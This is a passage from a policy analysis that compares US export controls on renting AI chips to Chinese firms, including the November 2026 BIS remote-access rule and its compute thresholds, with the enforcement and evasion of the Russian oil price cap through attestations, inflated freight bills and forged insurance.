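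One of those exceptions relied on a certificate similar to the price cap's attestation. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the buyer in certain transactions had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a group of 18 trusted places, and renting out access counted as a transfer. BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment of any order above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Companies could also seek approval in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a trusted company from the United States or certain partner countries could get a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere, while companies from other countries could get one for specified locations.

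The AI Diffusion Rule never had a real test, because in May 2025 Trump's officials said they would leave it unenforced. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

In January 2026 BIS attached know-your-customer conditions to the sale of some chips to China itself. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse a licence for them. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer checks its own customers and must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will:

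- give military or blacklisted users remote access to the chips;
- pass on the parameters of a model trained on them to anyone whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees;
- give military or blacklisted users remote access to such a model.

These conditions govern who may use a model after training, not how the developer trains it. They also place a considerable burden on the exporter, which has to vouch for its customer's customers inside China. BIS promises to confirm the exporter's statements routinely, "using any methods it deems appropriate", but it has few ways of inspecting a data centre in Hangzhou.

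The January rule gave a Chinese company a better chance of getting H200s in China than through a subsidiary abroad, because BIS kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Exporters then became unsure whether they needed a licence to supply such subsidiaries. The requirement dated from November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had incorporated it for the fastest chips, and BIS was not enforcing that rule. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese AI companies might have used the confusion to acquire Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

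BIS answered on 31 May with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said the requirement had applied all along to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company itself was located. Exporters therefore had to trace a buyer's ultimate owner, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised. Data-centre operators acting in good faith could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". The guidance settled who could buy chips, but a Chinese company that only wanted to rent them could still argue that the 2009 opinion protected it.

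Meanwhile, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would give BIS explicit power to control remote access to chips the way it controls their export. In November BIS went ahead under a 2018 export control law.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that it was meant to stop companies from evading the limits on chip shipments by renting computing in third countries. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

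BIS applied the licence requirement to the chips and did not declare that renting computing power is an export. Anyone who exports advanced chips, or transfers them abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

This gives the rule a longer reach than the oil price cap, which an Indian shipowner can ignore. American export law applies to a chip made with American technology wherever the chip goes, so BIS claims authority over a Malaysian company running a data centre in Malaysia. US export rules often disregard a small share of American parts in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this allowance does not apply here, so the chips are still covered after being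 built into a server abroad.

In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided the facts. An operator that never asks who its tenants are would therefore struggle to plead ignorance. The standard resembles the one for British insurers under the price cap.

The customer's nationality depends on where the company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rules by renting through an Irish subsidiary, or through a reseller, because indirect access also counts. The rules are harder to apply to a start-up with Chinese founders and investors but a genuine head office in Singapore. BIS expects exporters and data centres to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, but the licence requirement itself depends on the location of the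 headquarters.

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million aggregate TPP. An operator cannot stay under this limit by splitting a customer's computing among several buildings if those buildings are what BIS calls linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. Export law treats a new use or user of a chip within a foreign country as a transfer. Suppose an operator in Norway buys 5,000 H100s to serve Norwegian banks and a year later wants to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It needs a licence to do so, even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. BIS's authority over a chip now lasts for the chip's whole working life, which closes, at least on paper, the gap in export controls that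 Egan and Heim pointed out.

Data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand with American chips, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese online shop can rent as many chips as it needs for its recommendations, but an operator relying on the exemption would need a way to check that the shop was not also training a language model.

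The second half of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this licence if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Microsoft can thus equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, though both would need a licence to rent a large cluster there to a Chinese company. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter licensing.

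### How much training the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12 million TPP is roughly 760 H100s. That is a small cluster by current standards. The same limit can also be converted into training time, because dividing TPP by the length of the numbers in use gives back the speed, whatever the mix of chips:

operations per second = aggregate TPP × 10^12 ÷ length in bits × utilisation

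With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold performs 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 386 days, compared with 29 days on 10,000 H100s. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years. No company competing at the frontier would wait that long, so for the largest models the threshold is almost a ban on renting without a licence.

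The limit is less restrictive for smaller models. Developers increasingly do part of their training with 8-bit numbers, which chips like the H100 process twice as fast. A FLOP count treats operations on shorter and longer numbers the same, so the run of 10^25 could take as little as 193 days if utilisation stayed the same. Some good models also need much less computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its leading model at the end of 2024, on a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. That would take about five months on 760 chips. A Chinese developer could rent enough computing to repeat the training without anyone applying for a licence.

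The threshold also does not limit a customer's total use. A developer could run 750 H100s continuously for years, or rent 700 from each of ten unrelated operators. Those ten clusters could run separate experiments or serve users, but training one model across them would be slow because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. Connecting the clusters for that purpose might also make them count as linked data centres.

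Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on, among other things, how BIS will add up the capacity. If BIS counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 H100s each would put the operator over the limit, although none of them could train a large model alone. Morrison Foerster also suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

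### Data centres built before the rule

BIS also made claims in the rule about the legal status of data centres that Chinese companies used before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". If the rule created a new requirement, nobody broke it before 19 November, but if it only clarified an existing one, companies that shipped chips for Chinese tenants without a licence in 2024 or 2025 could face large penalties.

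The opinions of 2009 and 2014 are the obvious basis for an objection. As Wiley reads the law, American export controls did not previously stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence. A company that planned a data centre on that basis can fairly complain if BIS now treats the arrangement as having been unlawful.

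There is also a case for BIS's view that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, and chips shipped to a Malaysian cloud provider are arguably "for" a Chinese customer who will use them from the first day. The 2009 opinion does not quite settle this, because it dealt with supplying computing power and barely covered shipping chips to the supplier. Still, the objectors seem to have the better case for ordinary rentals. BIS would hardly have needed a new section of the regulations if the earlier rule had already covered every such customer, and it describes that section as establishing new controls.

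### Who the customer is and how it trains

The new control on data centres is legally an end-use control, because the "use" that requires a licence is supplying computing power to certain companies. In practice, it works like an end-user control with a size limit. The hypothetical customers below show that the need for a licence depends little on the training itself.

| Customer and activity | Does the data-centre control require a licence? |
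|---|---|
| An American developer trains a model of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 H100s in Norway | No |
| A Chinese developer trains a language model on 700 H100s in Norway | No, the cluster is below the threshold |
| The same developer rents 1,000 H100s there | Yes |
| The Irish subsidiary of a Chinese drug company uses 1,000 H100s to study proteins | Yes |
| A Chinese online shop uses 5,000 H100s in Norway for product recommendations | No, recommender systems are exempt |
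| A Chinese developer trains a language model on 5,000 H100s in Texas | Apparently not |

The result in the last row follows from the control's basis in export law. BIS describes the control as applying to overseas data centres, and a chip delivered from an American factory to Texas has not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have required at least an identity check on this customer, and perhaps a report on the training run.

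The American developer in the first row could be training an extremely dangerous model, but the rule does not require the operator in Norway to ask how large the run is, whether anyone has tested the model or whether a regulator knows about it. The drug company, however, needs a licence for work that no proposed rule on AI training would cover.

To enforce such rules, a government could reuse part of the system, since operators must now find out who their tenants are and how much capacity they have. Asking tenants for a regulator's receipt as well would add little paperwork. For American developers training at home, this requirement would need a different legal basis, because export law does not apply to them. BIS may already be able to enforce training rules on Chinese customers. It reviews applications under the new control case by case, so it could approve a rental on condition that the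 developer reports its training run or accepts a safety test. The developer could then keep the service by complying, whereas at present it would have to move its headquarters.

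## What the price cap did to Russian oil revenue

A rule binds if it changes what people do. The oil price cap may not have been binding in early 2023. That March, Urals crude sold at Russian ports for about 44 dollars a barrel, well below the cap of 60, so sellers could comply without lowering their price. Economists still disagree about why the price was so low and whether the cap contributed.

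### Two measures on one day

The EU's embargo on seaborne Russian crude began on the same day as the cap, in December 2022, and its embargo on refined products began with the caps on those products two months later. A fall in Russia's earnings after those dates could be due to the loss of European customers, the cap, or the world oil price, which had been falling since June 2022.

The effect of the cap also depends on the alternative. Compared with the EU's original plan for a full ban on services, the cap probably held down the world price. If the alternative was an embargo with no limits on services, the effect depends on whether the cap made Russian oil any cheaper. Catherine Wolfram, who worked on the policy at the US Treasury, objects in *Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil* (2024) that nobody was proposing an embargo alone. That is true of the politics of 2022, but the comparison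 still matters to anyone deciding whether to add a price condition to an embargo.

In theory, a cap can reduce an exporter's revenue without reducing supply. *A Theory of Price Caps on Non-Renewable Resources* (Johnson, Rachel and Wolfram, 2023) models the exporter's decision. A large exporter may hold oil back because selling less raises the price of the rest, or because the oil might fetch more later. A firm cap weakens both motives, since the exporter could not collect the higher price. A tightly enforced cap can therefore raise output, as Rachel and Wolfram explain in the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*. Leaks or weak enforcement make a cap less effective, and Johnson and colleagues give the cap on Russian oil as an example.

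### Where the discount came from

Russia's customs records are the closest thing to direct evidence. In *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2023) used these records and found that Russia redirected its crude from Europe to India, China and Turkey, but had to accept large discounts in the parts of the market where the coming embargo had reduced demand.

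Prices were higher on Russia's Pacific coast, which had depended much less on European buyers. *Russian Oil Exports Under International Sanctions* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2023) puts the average price at the port of Kozmino at about 73 dollars a barrel in the first quarter of 2023, with 96% of the oil selling above the cap. A substantial share of shipments still involved ships with Western owners or insurers, which suggests that some of these shipments violated the cap.

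Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024), in *The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap*, tried to divide the discount into its causes. Indian refineries compare oils by delivered cost, so Russian sellers have to absorb any extra cost of shipping from the Baltic rather than the Persian Gulf. At Russian ports, Urals sold for about 2 dollars below the world price in January 2022 and 34 dollars below it by March 2023. Shipping and insuring a barrel to India then cost about 17 dollars, compared with 2 dollars for the old voyage to Rotterdam. Longer and more expensive voyages therefore explain about 15 dollars of the 32-dollar increase, leaving about 17 dollars unexplained.

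Kilian and colleagues attribute the remaining 17 dollars to India's bargaining power as the only large buyer left for Urals. To see whether this was plausible, they built a model with separate markets for Urals sold to India, ESPO (the grade shipped from Kozmino mainly to China), and everyone else's oil. The model has a parameter for the buyer's power, which ranges from 1 if the buyer has none to 0.5 if a single buyer exploits its position fully. Fitting the model to March 2023 prices gave 0.87 for India and 0.83 for China, so neither country needed an implausible amount of power to produce the discounts.

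| Cause of the fall in price, January 2022 to March 2023 | Urals (dollars a barrel) | ESPO (dollars a barrel) |
|---|---|---|
| World supply and demand | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Costlier voyages | 15.7 | 3.3 |
| Buyers' bargaining power | 18.7 | 7.9 |
| Total | 42.4 | 19.2 |

The model leaves out the price cap because Urals was selling well below it and ESPO well above it. Its good fit shows that the prices can be explained without the cap, but not that the cap had no effect. The row for bargaining power contains everything that the world market and freight costs don't explain, including any profit that Russian companies hid in inflated freight invoices.

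Indian import prices provide some independent support for the bargaining explanation. Before the war, Urals cost India about 3 dollars a barrel more than its other imported oil. From March to December 2022, it cost about 6 dollars less. Almost all of that 9-dollar swing came before the cap began.

The same method produces a much smaller loss of revenue than the official figure. Russia's earnings from crude and refined products were 43% lower in February 2023 than in January 2022. American officials cited a fall of about 40% as evidence that the cap was working, but oil had become cheaper everywhere. Kilian and colleagues estimated what Russia's crude would have earned if its price had simply followed Brent, the main world benchmark. By that measure, sanctions of all kinds reduced Russia's crude revenue by 26% in March 2023. The shortfall had already reached 36% in mid-2022, when Western buyers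 were avoiding Russian oil largely by choice. Kilian and colleagues kept the 32-dollar estimate in the version of the paper that the *Energy Journal* published in 2026.

### Whether fear of penalties lowered the price

Wolfram argues that the cap can lower the price Russia receives even when that price is far from the $60 cap. An insurer that cannot see what a cargo sold for risks a penalty on every Russian cargo it insures, so it charges extra. If refineries won't pay more for delivered oil to cover that charge, it reduces what Russia receives.

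Kilian, Rapson and Schipper reply in *Response to “Understanding the Price Cap on Russian Oil”* that this argument contradicts itself. If the insurer can verify the price, it has no risk to charge for, and if the price is unverifiable, governments cannot enforce the cap, so there is still no risk. They overlook that an insurer would reasonably worry about an investigator who can demand bank records and may discover, years later, a price the insurer could not see.

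The size of the charge is harder to establish. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that sanctions added roughly 7 to 9 dollars a barrel to the cost of delivering Urals from the Baltic to Asia. Wolfram treats this amount as the premium for risk, while Kilian and colleagues say it is the whole cost of insurance and freight. The sentence Johnson and Wolfram quote from the article does attribute the added cost to sanctions, but not to the cap in particular. By April 2024, less than a quarter of Russian oil shipments seemed to have Western insurance.

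The best evidence that the cap worked comes from 16 November 2023, when the US imposed sanctions on three more companies that it accused of handling oil sold above the cap. The discount on Urals soon widened by more than 20% compared with the previous four weeks. Johnson and Wolfram admit that this evidence is circumstantial, and similar sanctions in October had little effect on prices. The discount narrowed again in early 2024. Johnson and Wolfram suggest that this happened because traders had stopped expecting penalties, but the growth of the shadow fleet and cheaper freight, which Kilian and colleagues emphasise, could also explain it.

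Johnson and Wolfram also argue that the cap improved the buyers' bargaining position, because an Indian refiner knew that Russia's alternative was to sell to someone else under the cap. If they are right, part of the 17 dollars was due to the cap. Price data alone cannot separate that part from the embargo's effect, since both would appear as the same discount. Wolfram suggests looking at refined products, which depended more on Western ships and went to many countries, so that no single buyer had much power. Discounts on these products seem to have grown after February 2023, but the cap and the embargo on them both began that month.

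The embargo and the longer voyages probably explain most of the discount on Russian oil in early 2023. The cap may have lowered Russia's price by a few more dollars a barrel when the United States was visibly punishing violators, and both camps agree that it pushed Russia into spending money on tankers. These effects are modest for a policy that governments publicly credited with a 40% fall in revenue, though they don't include anything the cap did to prevent a worldwide price shock.

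### Prices after the war in the Gulf

India could bargain hard in 2023 because plenty of other oil was available. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 cut off much of that oil. In a November report, the European Commission described Russia as "regaining negotiating power" (covered in Powers, 2026, *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline*).

Russia earned 21.1 billion dollars from oil exports in October 2026, up from 17.5 billion in September, according to the KSE Institute (2026), a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. Its oil sold for an average of 102.7 dollars a barrel, 22.3 dollars below the world price. That discount was about 18%, compared with 43% for Urals crude in March 2023, though the newer figure covers all Russian oil. Wickenden's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) reports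 that revenue from seaborne crude was the highest since the data began in January 2022. gCaptain's *Russia Oil Revenues Hit Five-Month High on Crude Rally, IEA Says* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency's total, which includes refined products, was the highest only since May. Russia was exporting unusually little fuel after months of attacks on its refineries and ports.

The price of Urals crude at Russia's western ports fell from 91 or 92 dollars a barrel to about 64 in November, according to Charter'97's *Prices For Russian Oil Have Plummeted* (2026). The main cause was a 35-dollar drop in Brent. Indian buyers also got larger discounts, and lower freight costs made up for only part of the loss. Russia's price fell by 30% in a month even though the European cap stayed at 44.10 dollars.

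High freight rates make the discount harder to interpret. When a war makes tankers expensive for everyone, any oil that has to travel a long way must sell for less at its port of origin. A wide discount on Urals may then reflect expensive shipping more than the effect of sanctions.

Prices are more useful for checking compliance. According to the KSE Institute, the shadow fleet carried 78% of Russia's seaborne crude in October, and other tankers carried the remaining 22%. Urals crude was trading at twice the European cap, so either the cargoes on those other tankers sold for no more than half the market price or, more plausibly, many of the attestations of compliance with the cap were false.

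Wickenden estimates that a fully enforced cap of 30 dollars, with lower caps on refined products, would have cut Russia's revenue from seaborne oil by 25% in October. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried 37% of the oil, and cutting the price of that share from 103 dollars to 30 would remove about 26% of the revenue. But this assumes that sellers would keep using those tankers even if they got less than a third of the market price for their oil. Many would surely switch to the shadow fleet, so 25% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

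### Measuring AI training from outside

These researchers used daily Brent prices, specialist agencies' estimates of the Urals price, customs records and data on ship movements, so they did not need to see contracts between Russian sellers and Indian refineries. The sources are far from perfect. Johnson and Wolfram averaged four sets of Urals prices because no two agreed, and Wickenden's figures imply oil revenue of about 18 billion dollars in October, 3 billion less than the KSE Institute's. The data are still good enough to show a breach when oil sells for 91 dollars under a 44-dollar cap.

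A training run has no such public figure. Chip-hours have a market price, but it doesn't show how large a run was or whether anyone tested the model. If every developer signed a statement that its runs were below 10^25 FLOP, an outsider would have almost nothing to check the statements against.

Regulators would have to measure quantities instead, beginning with the number of chips at each site. Sellers' records could supply that number, which limits how much computation the site can perform. Ten thousand H100s, for example, could perform at most 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days at their full rated speed. Providers could then report the chip-hours that each customer used. Those hours, the provider's own use and the idle time should add up to the hours available, and a large gap would be a reason to investigate.

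Electricity use can be checked without trusting the provider, because the grid company usually has its own meter. If a provider declares 5,000 H100s at a site that draws 14 megawatts, the site probably has twice as many. Meter readings don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, so they are better for finding undeclared chips than undeclared training runs.

Perfect compliance would not show that a rule had constrained developers. A developer that never planned to exceed a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP complies as easily as sellers of Urals crude at $44 a barrel did under the $60 cap. To tell whether the rule had an effect, regulators would need usage data from before it began. They could also look for an unusual number of training runs that stop just below the threshold, much as economists look for taxpayers who report incomes just below a higher tax band. Such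 a cluster could mean that developers had kept their runs smaller, or that they were splitting or misreporting them, which is another reason to collect data on chip-hours independently.

Starting measures on different days would also help. BIS's November 2026 rule introduced limits on both computing rentals to Chinese companies and chip sales to countries such as Malaysia at the same time. If Chinese companies rent less computing in Malaysia in 2027, either limit could be the cause. Unless customers leaving Malaysia move to Norway, Norway would be a better test, because only the rental limit is new there.

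BIS could get part of the missing baseline from the licence applications due by 17 February 2027, which should describe large rentals that began under the old rules. But operators that drop their Chinese customers have no reason to apply, so the applications will leave out some of the companies whose behaviour the rule changed most.

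## False statements about the price of oil

The shipowner and the insurer of the cargo from Primorsk rely on an attestation because they have no part in the sale and do not see the price. A trader who paid more than the cap can therefore try to get Western insurance by signing a false attestation.

### Who sees the price

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2022), divided firms into three tiers by how easily they can learn the price. Its British counterpart, OFSI, now splits the firms least able to learn the price into two tiers, and the table follows the British version.

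| Tier | Firms | Access to the price | What they must obtain and keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Traders, brokers, refiners, importers | They see it in the contract | Invoices, contracts or proof of payment, and a breakdown of other costs |
| 2 | Banks financing a particular cargo, charterers, customs brokers | They can sometimes ask for it | Price documents where practicable, otherwise a signed statement |
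| 3A | Shipowners, protection and indemnity clubs, other insurers | Little or none | A signed statement for each voyage |
| 3B | Reinsurers, banks giving general loans | Little or none | A clause in the contract |

For the cargo from Primorsk, the trader in Dubai holds the contract and the invoice. Before the tanker loads, the trader gives the bank a signed statement, and the bank may also ask for the invoice. The trader gives another statement to the shipowner, who then signs one for the insurer. OFSI's model form lets a signatory attest either that it holds price information or that it has someone else's signed statement. The insurer may therefore have only the shipowner's statement that it received one from the trader.

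OFAC at first required American firms to keep these records for five years, and extended the period to ten in March 2025. British firms must keep theirs for at least four years after the end of the calendar year. British traders must also report each contract to OFSI within 40 days. A trader in Dubai has no such duty, so a British bank that deals with one must report the contract to OFSI within 60 days.

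Sanctions law often imposes strict liability, so a government can penalise a firm for a breach it knew nothing about. The safe harbour removes that risk for a provider that collected the right papers in good faith and made the checks customary in its industry. OFAC promised that such firms "will not face OFAC penalties". OFSI is more guarded and "does not anticipate" acting against them. Neither office protects the person who signed the false statement. A provider may lose its protection if it ignores a warning sign, such as a customer's reluctance to hand over documents.

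Even if a false statement is found, the cargo may still be delivered. OFSI considers it unreasonable for an insurer to withdraw cover while the tanker is at sea. If the problem is discovered soon after departure, the ship would normally return to port, but not if the port is in Russia. The tanker from Primorsk would carry on to Gujarat and deliver the oil, and the insurer would withdraw cover afterwards.

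### The changes of December 2023

At first, OFAC let an insurer meet its duty once a year, through a clause in the annual policy promising that any Russian oil on the ship would be priced within the cap. The promise covered every cargo the ship carried that year, including oil that nobody had bought when the promise was made.

In December 2023, the cap's second year, the coalition tightened the rules, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Tightens the Price Cap with New Sanctions and Updated Guidance* (2023). Shipowners and insurers now need a new statement within 30 days of each loading. Traders must also keep a separate record of what they paid for freight, insurance, customs and port services and supply it on request, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. American firms had until 19 February 2024 to comply, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *OFAC Issues New Guidance Concerning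 the Price Cap Policy for Russia’s Oil*. Under the British rules, moving the oil to another ship at sea starts a new voyage and requires a new statement.

The new timetable still allows a long delay. The voyage from Primorsk to Gujarat takes about a month, so an insurer may receive the statement for a cargo just as the tanker arrives.

Britain has since left the attestation rules largely alone. OFSI's *Changes to Oil Price Cap attestation model come into force* (2024) logs amendments up to January 2026, and these changed only product codes, transition periods and the date of a lower cap. The lower cap created a new opportunity to cheat, because an OFSI notice allowed oil bought under contracts dated before 31 January 2026 to travel at the old cap of 47.60 dollars until 16 April. Until then, a trader could in principle gain 3.50 dollars a barrel by backdating a contract, and an insurer had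 to rely on the trader for the date as well as the price.

### A false price

A trader who pays 75 dollars a barrel can sign a statement that the price was 60 or less. In December 2023 the U.S. Treasury listed four tankers, the SCF Primorye, HS Atlantica, NS Champion and Viktor Bakaev, that had carried Russian crude priced above 60 dollars while using an American service provider. It did not name the provider or describe the provider's paperwork. The provider either held a false statement or had failed to collect any statement. The Treasury had sanctioned the companies that owned the ships, which makes a false statement seem more likely.

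The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) made a similar allegation about British insurers. *UK-insured tankers allegedly ship Russian oil above price cap violating EU/G7 sanctions* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2024) reports CREA's finding that eight tankers with British protection and indemnity insurance carried crude priced above the cap between October and December 2023. CREA estimated that the breaches earned Russia an extra 87 million pounds, or 27%. If the 27% is relative to the cap, the oil sold for about 76 dollars a barrel.

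NorthStandard was one of the clubs that responded to the allegation. Its representative Mike Salthouse had said earlier that year, in The National's *Boom time for UK insurers of Russian oil shipments despite sanctions* (2024), that every cargo on a club-insured ship would have "valid attestations". He and the centre could both be right, because an attestation can meet the formal requirements and still give the wrong price.

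The reliability of a statement about the price of oil depends largely on who signs it. By the end of 2023, little-known traders with hidden owners were shipping up to half of Russia's oil exports, according to the U.S. Treasury. One of them was Bellatrix Energy of Hong Kong, whose chartered ships had called at Russian ports more than 150 times in about six months. Bellatrix had also borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars from a Russian state-owned bank. Another Hong Kong company, Covart Energy, had chartered three of the four tankers on the Treasury's list. The Treasury imposed sanctions on both traders.

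Meduza's *Inside Russia's shadow oil trade* (2026) summarises court documents, reviewed by The Wall Street Journal, from a dispute between a former Rosneft executive and two Azerbaijani businessmen. A network of companies linked to the two businessmen had become one of Rosneft's main traders. Neither these documents nor the sanctions on Bellatrix prove that any particular attestation was false, but they show how little independence the signatory may have. A buyer and seller with opposing interests will usually want the contract to record the real price. But Chatham House, a London research institute, points out that misreporting is easy when the two are affiliated or trust each other enough to collude.

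### A true price with inflated freight

The cap limits what the buyer pays for the oil, not for shipping, insurance or customs. OFAC saw from the start that a seller could hide part of the oil price in those charges, so it required traders to invoice them separately and at commercially reasonable rates.

Suppose an Indian refinery pays $80 a barrel for delivered oil when the cap is $60, and transport really costs $8. The oil is then worth $72 at Primorsk, $12 more than the cap allows. The seller invoices the oil at $60, and an affiliated shipping company charges $20 for transport.

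| | Real value per barrel | Invoice per barrel | Real value, 700,000 barrels | Invoice, 700,000 barrels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | $72 | $60 | $50.4 million | $42 million |
| Transport | $8 | $20 | $5.6 million | $14 million |
| Total | $80 | $80 | $56 million | $56 million |

The shipping company receives 12 dollars a barrel more than the voyage costs, or 8.4 million dollars on the cargo. If the cap had worked as intended, the refinery would have paid 68 dollars a barrel and kept the 8.4 million dollars. The trader's statement that the oil cost 60 dollars a barrel still matches the contract, the invoice and the bank transfer, so someone who checks only the price of the oil will find nothing wrong.

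According to Chatham House, the extra money flows to offshore companies controlled by Russian businesses with informal ties to the state. The money may then pay for embargoed components or covert operations without passing through the federal budget. The fraud could therefore reduce the Russian government's tax revenue even as it defeats the cap. Richard Bronze of the research company Energy Aspects told the UK Parliament in May 2024 that Russia had changed its tax rules so that oil companies bore more of the loss from lower prices.

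The obvious way to check a freight bill is to compare it with market rates, and OFSI asks firms to report charges that differ significantly from them. This works best when the market is calm. Kilian and colleagues put the cost of shipping and insuring a barrel to India in March 2023 at about 17 dollars, so a bill for 20 would hardly have stood out. A lower cap makes the trick easier to spot. Under the current cap of 44.10 dollars, the same sale would need a transport bill of 35.90, more than four times the real cost.

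Before December 2023, violators used vague costs to hide prices above the cap, according to Finkelstein on the legal website JD Supra. Itemised records show the freight charge as a separate figure that someone can question. But if the affiliated shipping company did charge 20 dollars, the record is accurate, so an investigator has to find out what the voyage should have cost and who owns the shipping company. This extra work is probably why descriptions of the method are easier to find than proven cases with a named ship and an invoice.

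A seller can also sell at the capped price to a related company abroad, which keeps the profit when it resells or refines the oil. Chatham House gives the example of Nayara Energy, an Indian company whose refinery Rosneft partly owns. The attestation for such a sale could be entirely true.

### Forged certificates

Some false papers misstate the oil's origin rather than its price. In November 2024 British officials warned that they had found shipments of Russian oil disguised as non-Russian with fabricated or falsified certificates of origin (OFSI, *Oil Price Cap (OPC) advisory*, 2024). If the forgery succeeds, the insurer treats the cargo as outside the cap and has no reason to ask for a price. The forgery can look plausible because genuine Kazakh oil reaches the sea through Russian pipelines. OFAC also lets firms rely on a certificate of origin unless they have reason to doubt it.

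The best-known case involved Ro Marine (also written Romarine), a company registered in Norway whose website listed dozens of tankers it claimed to insure. The Norwegian authorities concluded that the insurance was fake, according to Reuters' *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway’s FSA Says* (2025). The news site Danwatch and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that Ro Marine had provided papers for more than 250 ships. TradeWinds, citing their investigation, reports that the company's office did not exist and that there was no evidence it had assets to pay a claim.

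Norway's financial supervisor ordered Ro Marine to stop and referred the case to the Oslo police, according to Duane Morris' *Norway*. The police investigated two Norwegians, a Russian and a Bulgarian over suspected false documents and unlicensed insurance, and TradeWinds reports that four people were charged. Ro Marine denied violating sanctions.

During insurance checks in the Baltic, seven tankers claimed to be insured by Ro Marine, and inspectors accepted their certificates for a while, partly because the company had a Norwegian address, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Uncovers Russian Scheme for Marine Insurance Fraud*.

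Better attestations would not have prevented this fraud, since a fake insurer has no reason to ask what the oil cost. The forgery undermined the British clubs' power over the oil trade, because a tanker that can satisfy a port with a worthless certificate does not need insurance from a British club. False ship registrations similarly weaken checks that depend on the flag state.

### What insurers can check

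The most common weakness may involve no dishonesty by the insurer. When the cap began, West P&I's *Sanctions* told shipowners that they and their insurers would have to check the price of Russian cargoes by obtaining contractual attestations, which are promises from their customers.

In later written evidence to Parliament, the International Group of P&I Clubs (2024) called the trader's statement "merely a self-declaration". Itemised costs did not solve the problem, because the same traders supplied them and neither clubs nor shipowners could check them. The clubs wanted governments to examine the traders more closely. They also objected that OFSI had begun asking about voyages their members might make in future, which the clubs could not know about.

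The clubs had a commercial reason to complain, since stricter rules cost them money and customers. But their claim that they cannot see the price is credible, because OFSI's own guidance lists them among the firms with little or no access to it. They also noted that nobody had yet accused a club of wrongdoing.

Insurers further from the cargo know even less. Emma Hardaker of Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told the UK Parliament that it was very difficult to see through reinsurance contracts to the underlying business. Lloyd's contracts suspend cover for anything that breaches sanctions, but Arabella Ramage of the Lloyd's Market Association explained that an insurer usually learns most when somebody makes a claim. An insurer may therefore discover a false statement about the price only if the tanker has an accident, and most tankers do not. A cloud provider that relied on a customer's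 declaration about a training run might have no similar event to prompt it to check.

As a stronger check, Isaac Levi of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air suggested in The National that shipowners should show their insurers bank statements proving what the oil cost. That would catch a trader who paid 75 dollars in a single transfer and reported 60, but not one who paid 60 for the oil and the other 15 through an inflated freight bill.

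### Whether false statements still serve a purpose

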